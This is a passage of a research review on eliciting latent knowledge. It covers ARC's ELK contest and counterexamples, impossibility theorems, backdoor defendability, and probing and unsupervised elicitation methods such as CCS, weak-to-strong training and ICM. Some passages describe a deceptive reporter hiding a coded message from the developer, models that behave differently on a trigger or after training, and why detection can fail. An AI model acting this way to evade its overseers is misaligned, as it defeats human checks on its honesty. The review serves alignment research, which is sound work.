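Abram Demski's prize-winning contest proposal creates scenes whose true answer the developer already knows. The developer starts with a state of the predictor in which the diamond is safe. She asks the reporter for the smallest change to that state that would make its answer "stolen" without changing the footage. She makes the change, resets the reporter so that it has no memory of the request, and asks it about the edited state. The footage still shows a diamond, so the simulator answers "safe", which she knows is wrong. Unlike the vault operator, she doesn't have to plan and carry out the theft, so the method could cover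 thefts too complex for anyone to stage.

ARC's write-up of the results gives two counterexamples. If each answer depends on variables spread throughout the predictor, there may be no small edit that changes one fact without changing others. A reporter might also include a coded message in its edit, so that after the reset it can read from the state which answer the developer expects. Adding random noise to the state might erase the message, but the reporter could repeat it in many places, and the noise could also disturb an honest reporter's answers.

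### What the contest produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample on its list, so that the breaker would have to invent a new one. An entrant could win without solving the problem. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000. A later reviewer of ARC's announcement wrote that, as far as they knew, the problem was still open.

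### Why not make the model use human concepts?

All six features depend on the predictor having concepts that people do not share. One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest post therefore proposed training the predictor to avoid such concepts, by giving it a higher score when researchers who examined its internals found them easier to understand. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose neurons matched no familiar concepts.

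One reply was that ruling out incomprehensible predictors could make the predictor worse. The best predictor that unrestricted training can find may be incomprehensible, and a developer who ruled it out could lose to a competitor who did not. The proposal might work if the loss in performance were small and developers agreed to accept it, but ARC wanted a method that does not rely on such an agreement.

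The commenter then asked why the same objection would not apply to every penalty, since they all push training away from a simple, fast simulator and towards a slower reporter. One reply was that the penalties change only the reporter. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of compute to train and the reporter takes 10. Doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, while restricting the predictor's concepts could make everything the system does worse. Another reply objected that rewarding interesting internals would produce neurons that look interesting but may have little to do with the predictions.

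Nobody in this exchange measured how much capability a model would lose by using human concepts. ARC assumes the loss could be large because it is preparing for the worst case. For developers who can accept a large loss, a further reply suggested training the model to predict what people would predict with help from AI assistants, rather than what will happen. This avoids the mismatch but gives up most of the reason for using a system that knows more than its supervisors.

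### What the worst-case claim says

Christiano and colleagues considered strategies that keep the predictor about as capable and as easy to train. For each one, they could describe a predictor that has the right answers to plain questions but for which the strategy might still produce a reporter that gives clearly wrong ones. The predictor can differ from one strategy to the next.

The claim does not cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. It also does not show how methods would perform on typical models, since a method counts as defeated even if it would fail on only one network in a trillion.

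ARC's counterexamples are weaker than the two-worlds argument, in which the evidence was identical by construction and every method had to fail in one of the worlds. A developer who can read the weights has more evidence. The counterexamples show that nobody has found a rule that reliably uses this evidence to choose the honest reporter, but they do not show that the evidence fits both a "yes" and a "no". ARC's work therefore supports Greenblatt's conclusion that some structure has to be assumed, but does not prove it.

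Inspecting the network by hand runs into the same difficulty. If one neuron stood for "the diamond is in the room", a researcher could read it, after checking that it did not stand for "people think the diamond is in the room". But if the correct translation is longer than the predictor itself, she could find many readings that look convincing and would need a rule to choose between them. A precise rule could also be used as a training penalty, so the breaker would look for a predictor that defeats it.

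### Is the worst case the right standard?

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method might fail soon after models overtake people, and they also give practical reasons for this standard. They can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and today's models may be too weak for the problem to appear. Requiring a method to work in every case also narrows the search. Even a counterexample that no network ever matches can help developers decide what to measure as models grow.

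One objection is that trained networks are not arbitrary, because gradient descent produces them from particular data. For language models, that data is mostly human writing, which is full of human concepts. Each counterexample also relies on something extreme, such as a translation that takes longer to describe than a person's whole model of the world. If the translation in real networks is short, a simple penalty on complexity might be enough.

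Christiano and colleagues accept that existing language models may think mostly in human concepts, but say that some of their thinking could be quite alien. They doubt that the messiness of real networks would help. A messy network probably does something like inference in a Bayes net among other things, and it would be strange if a method worked on that network but failed in the simple case, where the model does only the inference. This argument is not decisive, because the method might rely on a regularity that training produces and the simple case lacks. They also suggest that messiness might only delay the failure, so that a method that breaks at a billion parameters in the simple case might last until a trillion in a real network.

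A developer who uses the objection has to say which regularity she is relying on, and that is a structural assumption. For example, she could assume that the honest translation is shorter than a model of her own reasoning. Experiments on existing networks could support this, but she would also need a reason to expect it to hold in larger ones.

The reviewer who found it strange to discard a proposal over a single counterexample also asked what the Alignment Research Center would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no solution. Christiano and colleagues' partial answer is to train their group of reporters, each able to raise the alarm, under different mixtures of the penalties described above, using the best labels they could get. They think this could plausibly work if the only difficulty is translating between two sets of concepts. They expect it would almost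 certainly break down for models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes.

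## Which parts of the argument have been proved?

ARC's counterexamples describe how a predictor might be organised, but they are not theorems. Researchers studying related questions have proved results about parts of the same argument. The obstacle to a method's success differs between these results, and it determines what a developer could do.

Some limits are informational. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, no computer can work out whether they were 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. The two-worlds argument describes a limit of this type, which only more evidence or an assumption can remove. Other limits are computational. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows how to find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A better method or a hint, such as the value of one of the primes, could remove that limit.

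### Translating activations into an algorithm

A developer who thinks she has found the honest translation of a predictor's activations needs a way to test it. Interpretability researchers often do this by swapping parts of the activations between two inputs. For example, a language model might have to complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. The researcher runs the model on another sentence, in which the giver is the first person named, and copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable into the run on Anna and Ben. If the model now answers "Ben", the swap had the effect it would have in the algorithm. The translation's score is the share of swaps that have the expected effect.

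Because the variable may be spread over many neurons, the researcher first applies an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. She swaps some of the new numbers and converts the list back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which describe the same activations along different axes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, a network aligns perfectly with every algorithm that solves the same task, so the test cannot distinguish between those algorithms. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and always produces different activations for different inputs. It also assumes that at every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead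 to it, and that the inputs are countable, as the set of all finite texts is.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since no two inputs share the same activations, the map can write a code that identifies the input into every one of the new numbers. A variable's value can then be looked up from the code in whichever number the researcher assigns to it. A swap creates a mixture of codes that no ordinary input produces. The map converts each mixture into activations that the network never normally uses, chosen so that the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough of these activations, because uncountably many lead to each answer and there are only countably many mixtures. The network therefore only has to keep its inputs distinct, because the map carries out the algorithm.

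For example, suppose two algorithms predict the same vault footage, one using a variable for where the diamond is and the other using a variable for what a guard would believe. If the five assumptions hold, both get a perfect score on the same predictor. So the developer cannot learn from a perfect score which variable the predictor tracks, unless she restricted the map beforehand.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. An untrained model has not learned who gives what to whom, so the map must have supplied the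 algorithm.

In the largest model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while the most complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task.

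The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. In a test on a small network, one algorithm's map stayed below 55% accuracy on 1.28 million training examples, although a map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted those 1,000 almost perfectly. The language-model maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A developer could therefore require a map to work on unfamiliar inputs. But to score a swap on those inputs, she has to know the variable's value, and in the vault's hard scenes she does not know where the diamond is.

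### Finding the right concepts without labels

A developer might instead hope that the right concepts will emerge from the data. Researchers who study disentangled representations assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate each image. They want an algorithm that, given only the images, finds a description in which each factor has its own variable.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentangled representations cannot be learned without supervision unless one makes assumptions about both the learning method and the data. They show that for any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many ways to replace them with new factors that have the same joint distribution but each depend on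 all of the old ones.

For example, suppose an object's east-west position *x* and north-south position *y* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then *u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*x* − *y*)/√2 are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One process generates images from *x* and *y*. Another starts with *u* and *v*, computes *x* and *y* from them, and then generates the images. Both processes produce the same images with the same probabilities. But moving the object east changes one variable in the first process and both in the second, so a method that separates the factors of one process mixes those of the other. The same construction works for factors that are not normally distributed, after transforming each one to be normal.

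This is the two-worlds argument with concepts in place of answers, and here too an assumption can help. For example, statisticians can recover independent signals from a mixture if the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed. Recovery is not guaranteed in general when the mixing can be non-linear.

Locatello and colleagues state the theorem only for independent factors, though they expect it to extend to others. They also stress that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To test whether existing methods did so, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. Some models were good, but the researchers could not identify them without labels for the true factors. *A Sober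 Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of success sometimes give different results about which representations are disentangled.

A developer who searches a predictor's activations for concepts without labels is in a similar position, with activations in place of images. But she can also see how the later layers use those activations, and the theorem does not cover that extra evidence. It also does not cover methods that look for a more specific property than independence, such as consistent answers. However, a separate theorem shows that consistency does not single out truth either.

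### Separating what a person wants from the mistakes she makes

Weak labels record a supervisor's behaviour. To use them well, a developer has to separate what the supervisor wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study whether behaviour alone allows this. They model a person as a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and carelessness. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

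Consider a night guard who checks the vault when the alarm rings and stays in his chair when it is silent. Each row of this table gives a reward function and a planner that together produce exactly this behaviour:

| What the guard wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To check the vault every night (1 for checking, 0 for staying) | Takes the best action when the alarm rings, but never gets up when it is silent |
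| Not to check the vault (−1 for checking, 0 for staying) | Takes the worst action when the alarm rings, and never gets up when it is silent |
| Nothing (0 for every action) | Follows a fixed routine, whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does (1 for that, 0 for anything else) | Always takes the best action |
| Not to do what he does (−1 for that, 0 for anything else) | Always takes the worst action |

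An assistant that believes the first row would check the vault on quiet nights, and one that believes the second would try to keep the guard in his chair while the alarm rings. Further observation cannot settle which row is right, because all five predict the same actions every night.

The general theorem has a one-line proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does. Whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function. For a single choice between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, the greatest loss is 2. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, and one that favours either action loses more on average if that action is the bad one.

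Preferring the simplest explanation cannot reliably distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and planner. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the guard's behaviour, so no pair that explains him can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. A programmer can build each of the last three rows from that description with a few extra lines, so those rows are all close to the shortest possible. The second row differs from the first only by two minus signs, so it is about as short. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour the sensible explanation by only a small margin.

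This part of the argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character program, so the result covers only languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the empty ones. If so, preferring simpler explanations would be misleading as well as unhelpful. Their evidence for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, and that people disagree about which choices are mistakes.

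People do judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they err, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only the guard's behaviour, whereas a developer can read a network's weights.

### Catching a model that behaves differently on rare inputs

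A predictor that answers honestly except in rare scenes resembles a model with a backdoor, which is a change that makes the model behave differently on a special input called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from ARC, ask when someone with full access to such a model can notice that it has just received the trigger. They define this by a game:

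1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model from a known class. Each model in the class answers yes or no to every input.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but it can differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the original model and a random input, or the altered model and the trigger. She can read the whole model and run it on random inputs, and she has to say which case she is in.

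The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time. Without the random draw, the original and altered models could exchange roles, and no defence would be possible.

Defendability is closely related to learnability. A class is learnable if a learner who sees enough answers from any model in the class can predict that model's answers on new inputs. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a model giving each possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule answers "yes" to a smaller number and "no" to a larger one.

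Christiano and colleagues first let the defender use unlimited computing time. Her best chance of winning is then below 100% by an amount proportional to *d* × ε, where *d* is the VC dimension, but never below the 50% she would get by guessing. Her strategy is to take many small random samples, use each one to predict what the model should answer on the given input, and raise the alarm if the model's answer differs from the majority prediction. For *d* = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, their proof guarantees that she wins at least about 98.5% of the time. If the altered model could differ on one input in a thousand, the proof would guarantee no better than guessing.

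A realistic defender has limited time, so the paper next requires her strategy to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Any class that is learnable in polynomial time is also defendable in polynomial time. Some classes are defendable but not learnable in polynomial time in a theoretical setting where every program can consult the same random function, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that this is also true for ordinary programs.

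"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" also shows that small decision trees are quicker to defend than to learn when inputs are uniformly random. The defender needs about as long as it takes to run the tree once. The defender checks how far down the tree the input travels, which is a fact about the model's internal workings rather than its answers.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, if the model can be any polynomial-size circuit, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker. This class of circuits is broad enough to include any practical neural network. Other cryptographic work shows that hidden behaviour can be infeasible to detect when the examiner has the model but not the input that triggers the behaviour.

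Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they resemble a system that cooperates during training and stops when it recognises that training is over. They point out that the comparison is imperfect because nobody draws a trigger at random for a trained system, so the assumption that makes defence possible may not hold. They also find defences that relearn the model unsatisfying, since a similar learning process may have produced the bad behaviour. They hope for more defences like the one for decision trees, but they have few examples.

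### Which limits are about information and which about computing power?

The table compares what each result lets a method use and what stops it.

| Result | What the method can use | What stops it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | Unlabelled data | Information | Labels, or assumptions about the method and the data |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | A person's complete behaviour | Information | Assumptions about what people want and how they err |
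| Sutter and colleagues | All of the network's activations, and swaps between them | The test accepts too many translations | Restrictions on the map |
| Christiano and colleagues, unlimited time | The whole model, random examples and the suspicious input | Information, once *d* × ε is large | Rarer differences or a simpler class |
| Christiano and colleagues, limited time | The same | Computing power, for general circuits | A narrower class or knowledge of how the model was made |

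The negative result for circuits is purely computational. The altered model can differ from the original on so few inputs that a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The evidence is never identical in two different worlds, but using it can take so much computation that a developer who has every weight still cannot find what she is looking for.

The theorem about alignment maps fits neither category. It shows that one popular test cannot distinguish between translations, but leaves open whether a different test on the same network could. None of these results proves Greenblatt's claim that weak supervision needs assumptions about a model's internals. The informational theorems apply to methods without access to the internals, as does Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result for training strategies that rely on behaviour alone. The two results that allow access to the internals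 show only that a particular test is uninformative and that a particular kind of search can take too long.

There is less evidence about trained networks. Armstrong and Mindermann ran no experiments, Locatello and colleagues trained their models on simple images, and Sutter and colleagues used small language models. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the altered circuits in their proof, though they find it much more plausible that training could make a network hard to read in a looser sense. A developer would also have a record of how the model was trained, including its training data, which their defender lacks. In their hard case, a defender who knew the secret used to make the altered model could easily detect the trigger, but it is an open question whether a training record would help as much.

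## Does the truth stand out inside a model enough to be found without labels?

One very general assumption about a model's internals is that truth is salient. A feature is more salient the more easily training, or a search without labels, picks it up from the model's activations. If the feature that tracks what the model takes to be true is more salient than the one that tracks what a supervisor would believe, a developer may not need good labels. She could search the activations for a feature that behaves as beliefs should, or let the model keep its own answer when it confidently disagrees with her labels.

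### Finding a probe from consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a search on one property of truth: the answer to a clear yes-or-no question cannot be both "yes" and "no". Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe in four steps:

1. Write every question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version in each pair is true and the other is false.
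2. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations at the end of the text.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" version. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true.

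Let *p*⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" version. The loss for one question is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The squared difference on the left is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement would make this term zero but be useless. The confidence term on the right rules that probe out, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. But a probe that gives every statement a probability of zero would also make the confidence term zero, so training needs both terms.

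| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's answer to a question is "yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above 0.5. A probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one also has a loss of zero, so Burns, Ye and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and flipped, then kept the better score. Choosing between the two uses the true labels, but a developer could make that choice with a few easy questions.

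CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five of the six language models tested. The sixth model was left out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them give each answer equally often. A probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7%.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This substantially affected only one model, whose direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. That model seems to have represented correct answers that it didn't give. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

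Burns, Ye and colleagues concluded that truth tends to be salient. CCS often worked with little data, sometimes with a single pair of statements. A simpler method without a consistency requirement did almost as well, with 70.1% accuracy. It finds the top principal component, the direction along which the differences between a statement's two versions vary most. If two such different methods find the same direction, that might mean truth is easy to find, or that both methods find whatever varies most, which happened to be the truth on these datasets.

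### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not favour truth over other features. For any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to every question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss with answers that follow the rule.

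In the vault example, *h* could be "the diamond is there" or "a guard watching the footage would believe the diamond is there". Both are consistent under negation, so the honest reporter and the supervisor simulator both have zero loss.

A further theorem covers real probes, which give probabilities between 0 and 1. Given any probe and any rule, you can replace both probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* on every question where the probe's answer differs from the rule's. The consistency term is unchanged because the two probabilities' sum stays the same distance from 1 (a sum of 1.1, for example, becomes 0.9). The original confidence term slightly favours low probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats *p* and 1 − *p* alike. The altered probe then has exactly the same loss as the original probe and gives the chosen rule's answers.

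These theorems are about the loss, not about which rule training finds. A linear probe may be unable to express most rules, and training will reach some of the rest more easily than others. CCS could still find the truth if truth were the most prominent feature that passes the test.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding other features to the data. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, but others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

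Real data doesn't contain random words of this kind, but it often contains opinions. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief, because a probe that detects whether the word "positive" appears twice would give the same answers.

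The next experiment rules out that explanation. The model had to name the topic of a text after reading examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. The examples explained that she always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The last text did not include Alice's opinion, so a probe could predict her answer only if the model had worked it out. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies and were accurate on other topics. The top principal component and a clustering method mostly gave the right answer. The supervisor simulator is a similar feature, since it also depends on working out what somebody would say.

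One response is to add more consistency requirements. These would rule out a person whose beliefs contradict each other, but not the guard, whose beliefs are wrong but consistent. She believes that the diamond is in the vault, that nobody has stolen it and that the camera works.

Another response, from Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, is that a model has few features that behave like truth, so a developer could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. A model predicts internet text better if it has features for what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those features could pass the same tests. Nobody has counted the truth-like features in a large model, so the disagreement remains open. Even if the list were short, a few easy questions could not separate the honest reporter from the guard.

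### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

Burns later led the OpenAI study of weak-to-strong generalization, which uses confidence differently. The strong model trains on weak labels, but the loss also rewards it for confidence in its own answers.

To measure success, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered (PGR). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out the formula:

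PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student recovers half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0. Because the ceiling requires correct labels, a developer can calculate the PGR only on tasks where she did not need a weak supervisor.

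The students and supervisors were models from the GPT-4 family, of very different sizes. These were the results in 2023:

| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
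| Chess puzzles | Close to zero for the smallest supervisors, and up to more than 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the replies first, which added 10 to 20 points |

No method helped in every setting. Training through a series of models gave small gains on the language datasets and none on chatbot preferences, and the confidence loss made small student models slightly worse.

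The confidence loss for one example is

(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The student's own answer is its probability rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Training the student on a single target that mixes the weak label with its own rounded answer gives the same loss.

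Suppose the supervisor, relying on a photograph, gives a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is in the vault, and the student gives 0.2. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.9. If the student's own answer is instead rounded to 0 and given a weight of α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the student's answer barely changes.

Now suppose the student has already started to imitate the supervisor and gives the wrong answer a probability of 80%. This rounds to 1, so the target becomes 0.225 + 0.75 = 0.975, and the loss pushes the student further into the mistake than the weak label alone would. The confidence loss strengthens whichever answer the student already favours. It helps if the student learns the truth before it learns to predict the supervisor's errors, and otherwise does harm.

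The method also assumes that "yes" and "no" answers are equally common. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of each batch of examples counts as "yes", which suits their datasets because they had balanced them. Using this cutoff usually made little difference, but it helped a lot in a few settings.

### When the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy

In the OpenAI experiments, large students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than small students did, although they trained on the same labels and had more capacity to fit them. The confidence loss reduced the copying further. The large students may have copied less simply because a small language model's mistakes are hard for a much larger one to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the mistakes in the labels.

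One test used linear probes trained on the activations of a single model. The weak probe used only some of the activations and the strong probe used all of them, so the strong probe could reproduce the weak probe's answers exactly. Training the strong probe on those answers made it little better than the weak probe. When it was trained instead on correct labels, flipped at random to give the same error rate, it did much better than its labels, as the theory of noisy labels predicts.

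A more direct test added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought, so the student only had to repeat that answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The questions and the student's knowledge of the subject hadn't changed, but the supervisor's opinion had become easier to find than the truth.

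Burns and colleagues warn that a human supervisor's mistakes may be much more salient to future systems than the small models' mistakes were to the students in their experiments. A language model that learns from human writing gets a lot of practice at predicting what people will think, but the students had no such practice with small models. They also point out that human-written training text probably included questions like the ones in their tests, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out.

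They partly addressed the second concern with an image experiment. The students were vision models that had learned from images without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The better student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so weak supervision recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the student's accuracy with correct labels. Salient concepts can therefore arise without human descriptions, at least for ordinary kinds of object.

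Training can also change how salient a feature is. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model, and full training with correct labels reached 82%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 78% when the model had first been trained on weak labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the truth easier for a linear probe to find, though the probe still needed correct labels.

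The confidence loss also did not produce large gains in every setting. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tried it on GPT-2-series models with a dataset about harmless replies and found only a slight improvement. That test used a weight of 0.2 because its batches were small and a higher weight would have made training less stable. Its models were also much closer in size than GPT-4 and its weakest supervisors, and Burns and colleagues had found the loss most useful for large gaps between supervisor and student.

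### Searching for labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses no labels from a supervisor. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them.

To score a set of labels, ICM shows the model every labelled example except one and asks how probable the remaining label is. It repeats this for each example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the set's mutual predictability. Then it subtracts the number of contradictions:

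Score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

The weight α balances the two parts. Without rules against contradiction, the method could label every claim "true", which would make each label easy to predict. The rules are simple: for example, two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A.

Suppose there are ten claims about the vault. If the labels are random, the model can do no better than 50% on each, and the mutual predictability is 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9. If the labels match the truth and the model predicts each with 90% probability, it is about −1.1. But labels that match what a guard would believe might also be predictable with 90% probability, which would give them the same score as the truth. At 95%, they would score higher, at about −0.5. The rules against contradiction would not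 exclude these labels, since the guard's beliefs are consistent.

Nobody can check every possible set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less often when the fall is larger or the search is further along. This lets it recover from early mistakes.

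Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 models. It matched training on correct labels for judging answers to school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset). It also did so for spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) with the 70-billion-parameter model, but did moderately worse with the 8-billion-parameter one. For judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from crowd workers. Because the results seemed suspiciously good, the researchers repeated the experiments on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings independently with different code.

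In the test closest to real weak supervision, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, given one by a man and one by a woman. Human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. ICM was right on about 80%, the same as with correct labels and much better than prompting with the annotators' labels.

Wen and colleagues also used the method on a commercial model. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained an assistant against that reward model. A separate reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. This is good evidence that a pretrained model can supply its own training labels for concepts that people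 write about often.

They also built a task on which ICM should fail. The developer secretly prefers poems that mention the sun, but the model is only told to judge which of two poems is better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects a good poem with the sun. In the vault example, the predictor does have the information the developer wants. But in both cases, ICM looks for the labelling most natural to the model, which may not be the one the developer has in mind.

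*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models, and repeated training on a model's own labels as related ways of making the model's answers jointly more probable. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that produces the data well. It also shows that the most coherent answers are the ones with the shortest description, when the pretrained model determines description length. This resembles the proposal to prefer simple reporters, but measures simplicity differently. The Alignment Research Center's objection may apply here too, because what people would believe could have a very short description under a model that learned from human writing.

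### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) that ordinary benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, nothing is more salient than truth, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that break each of these conditions.

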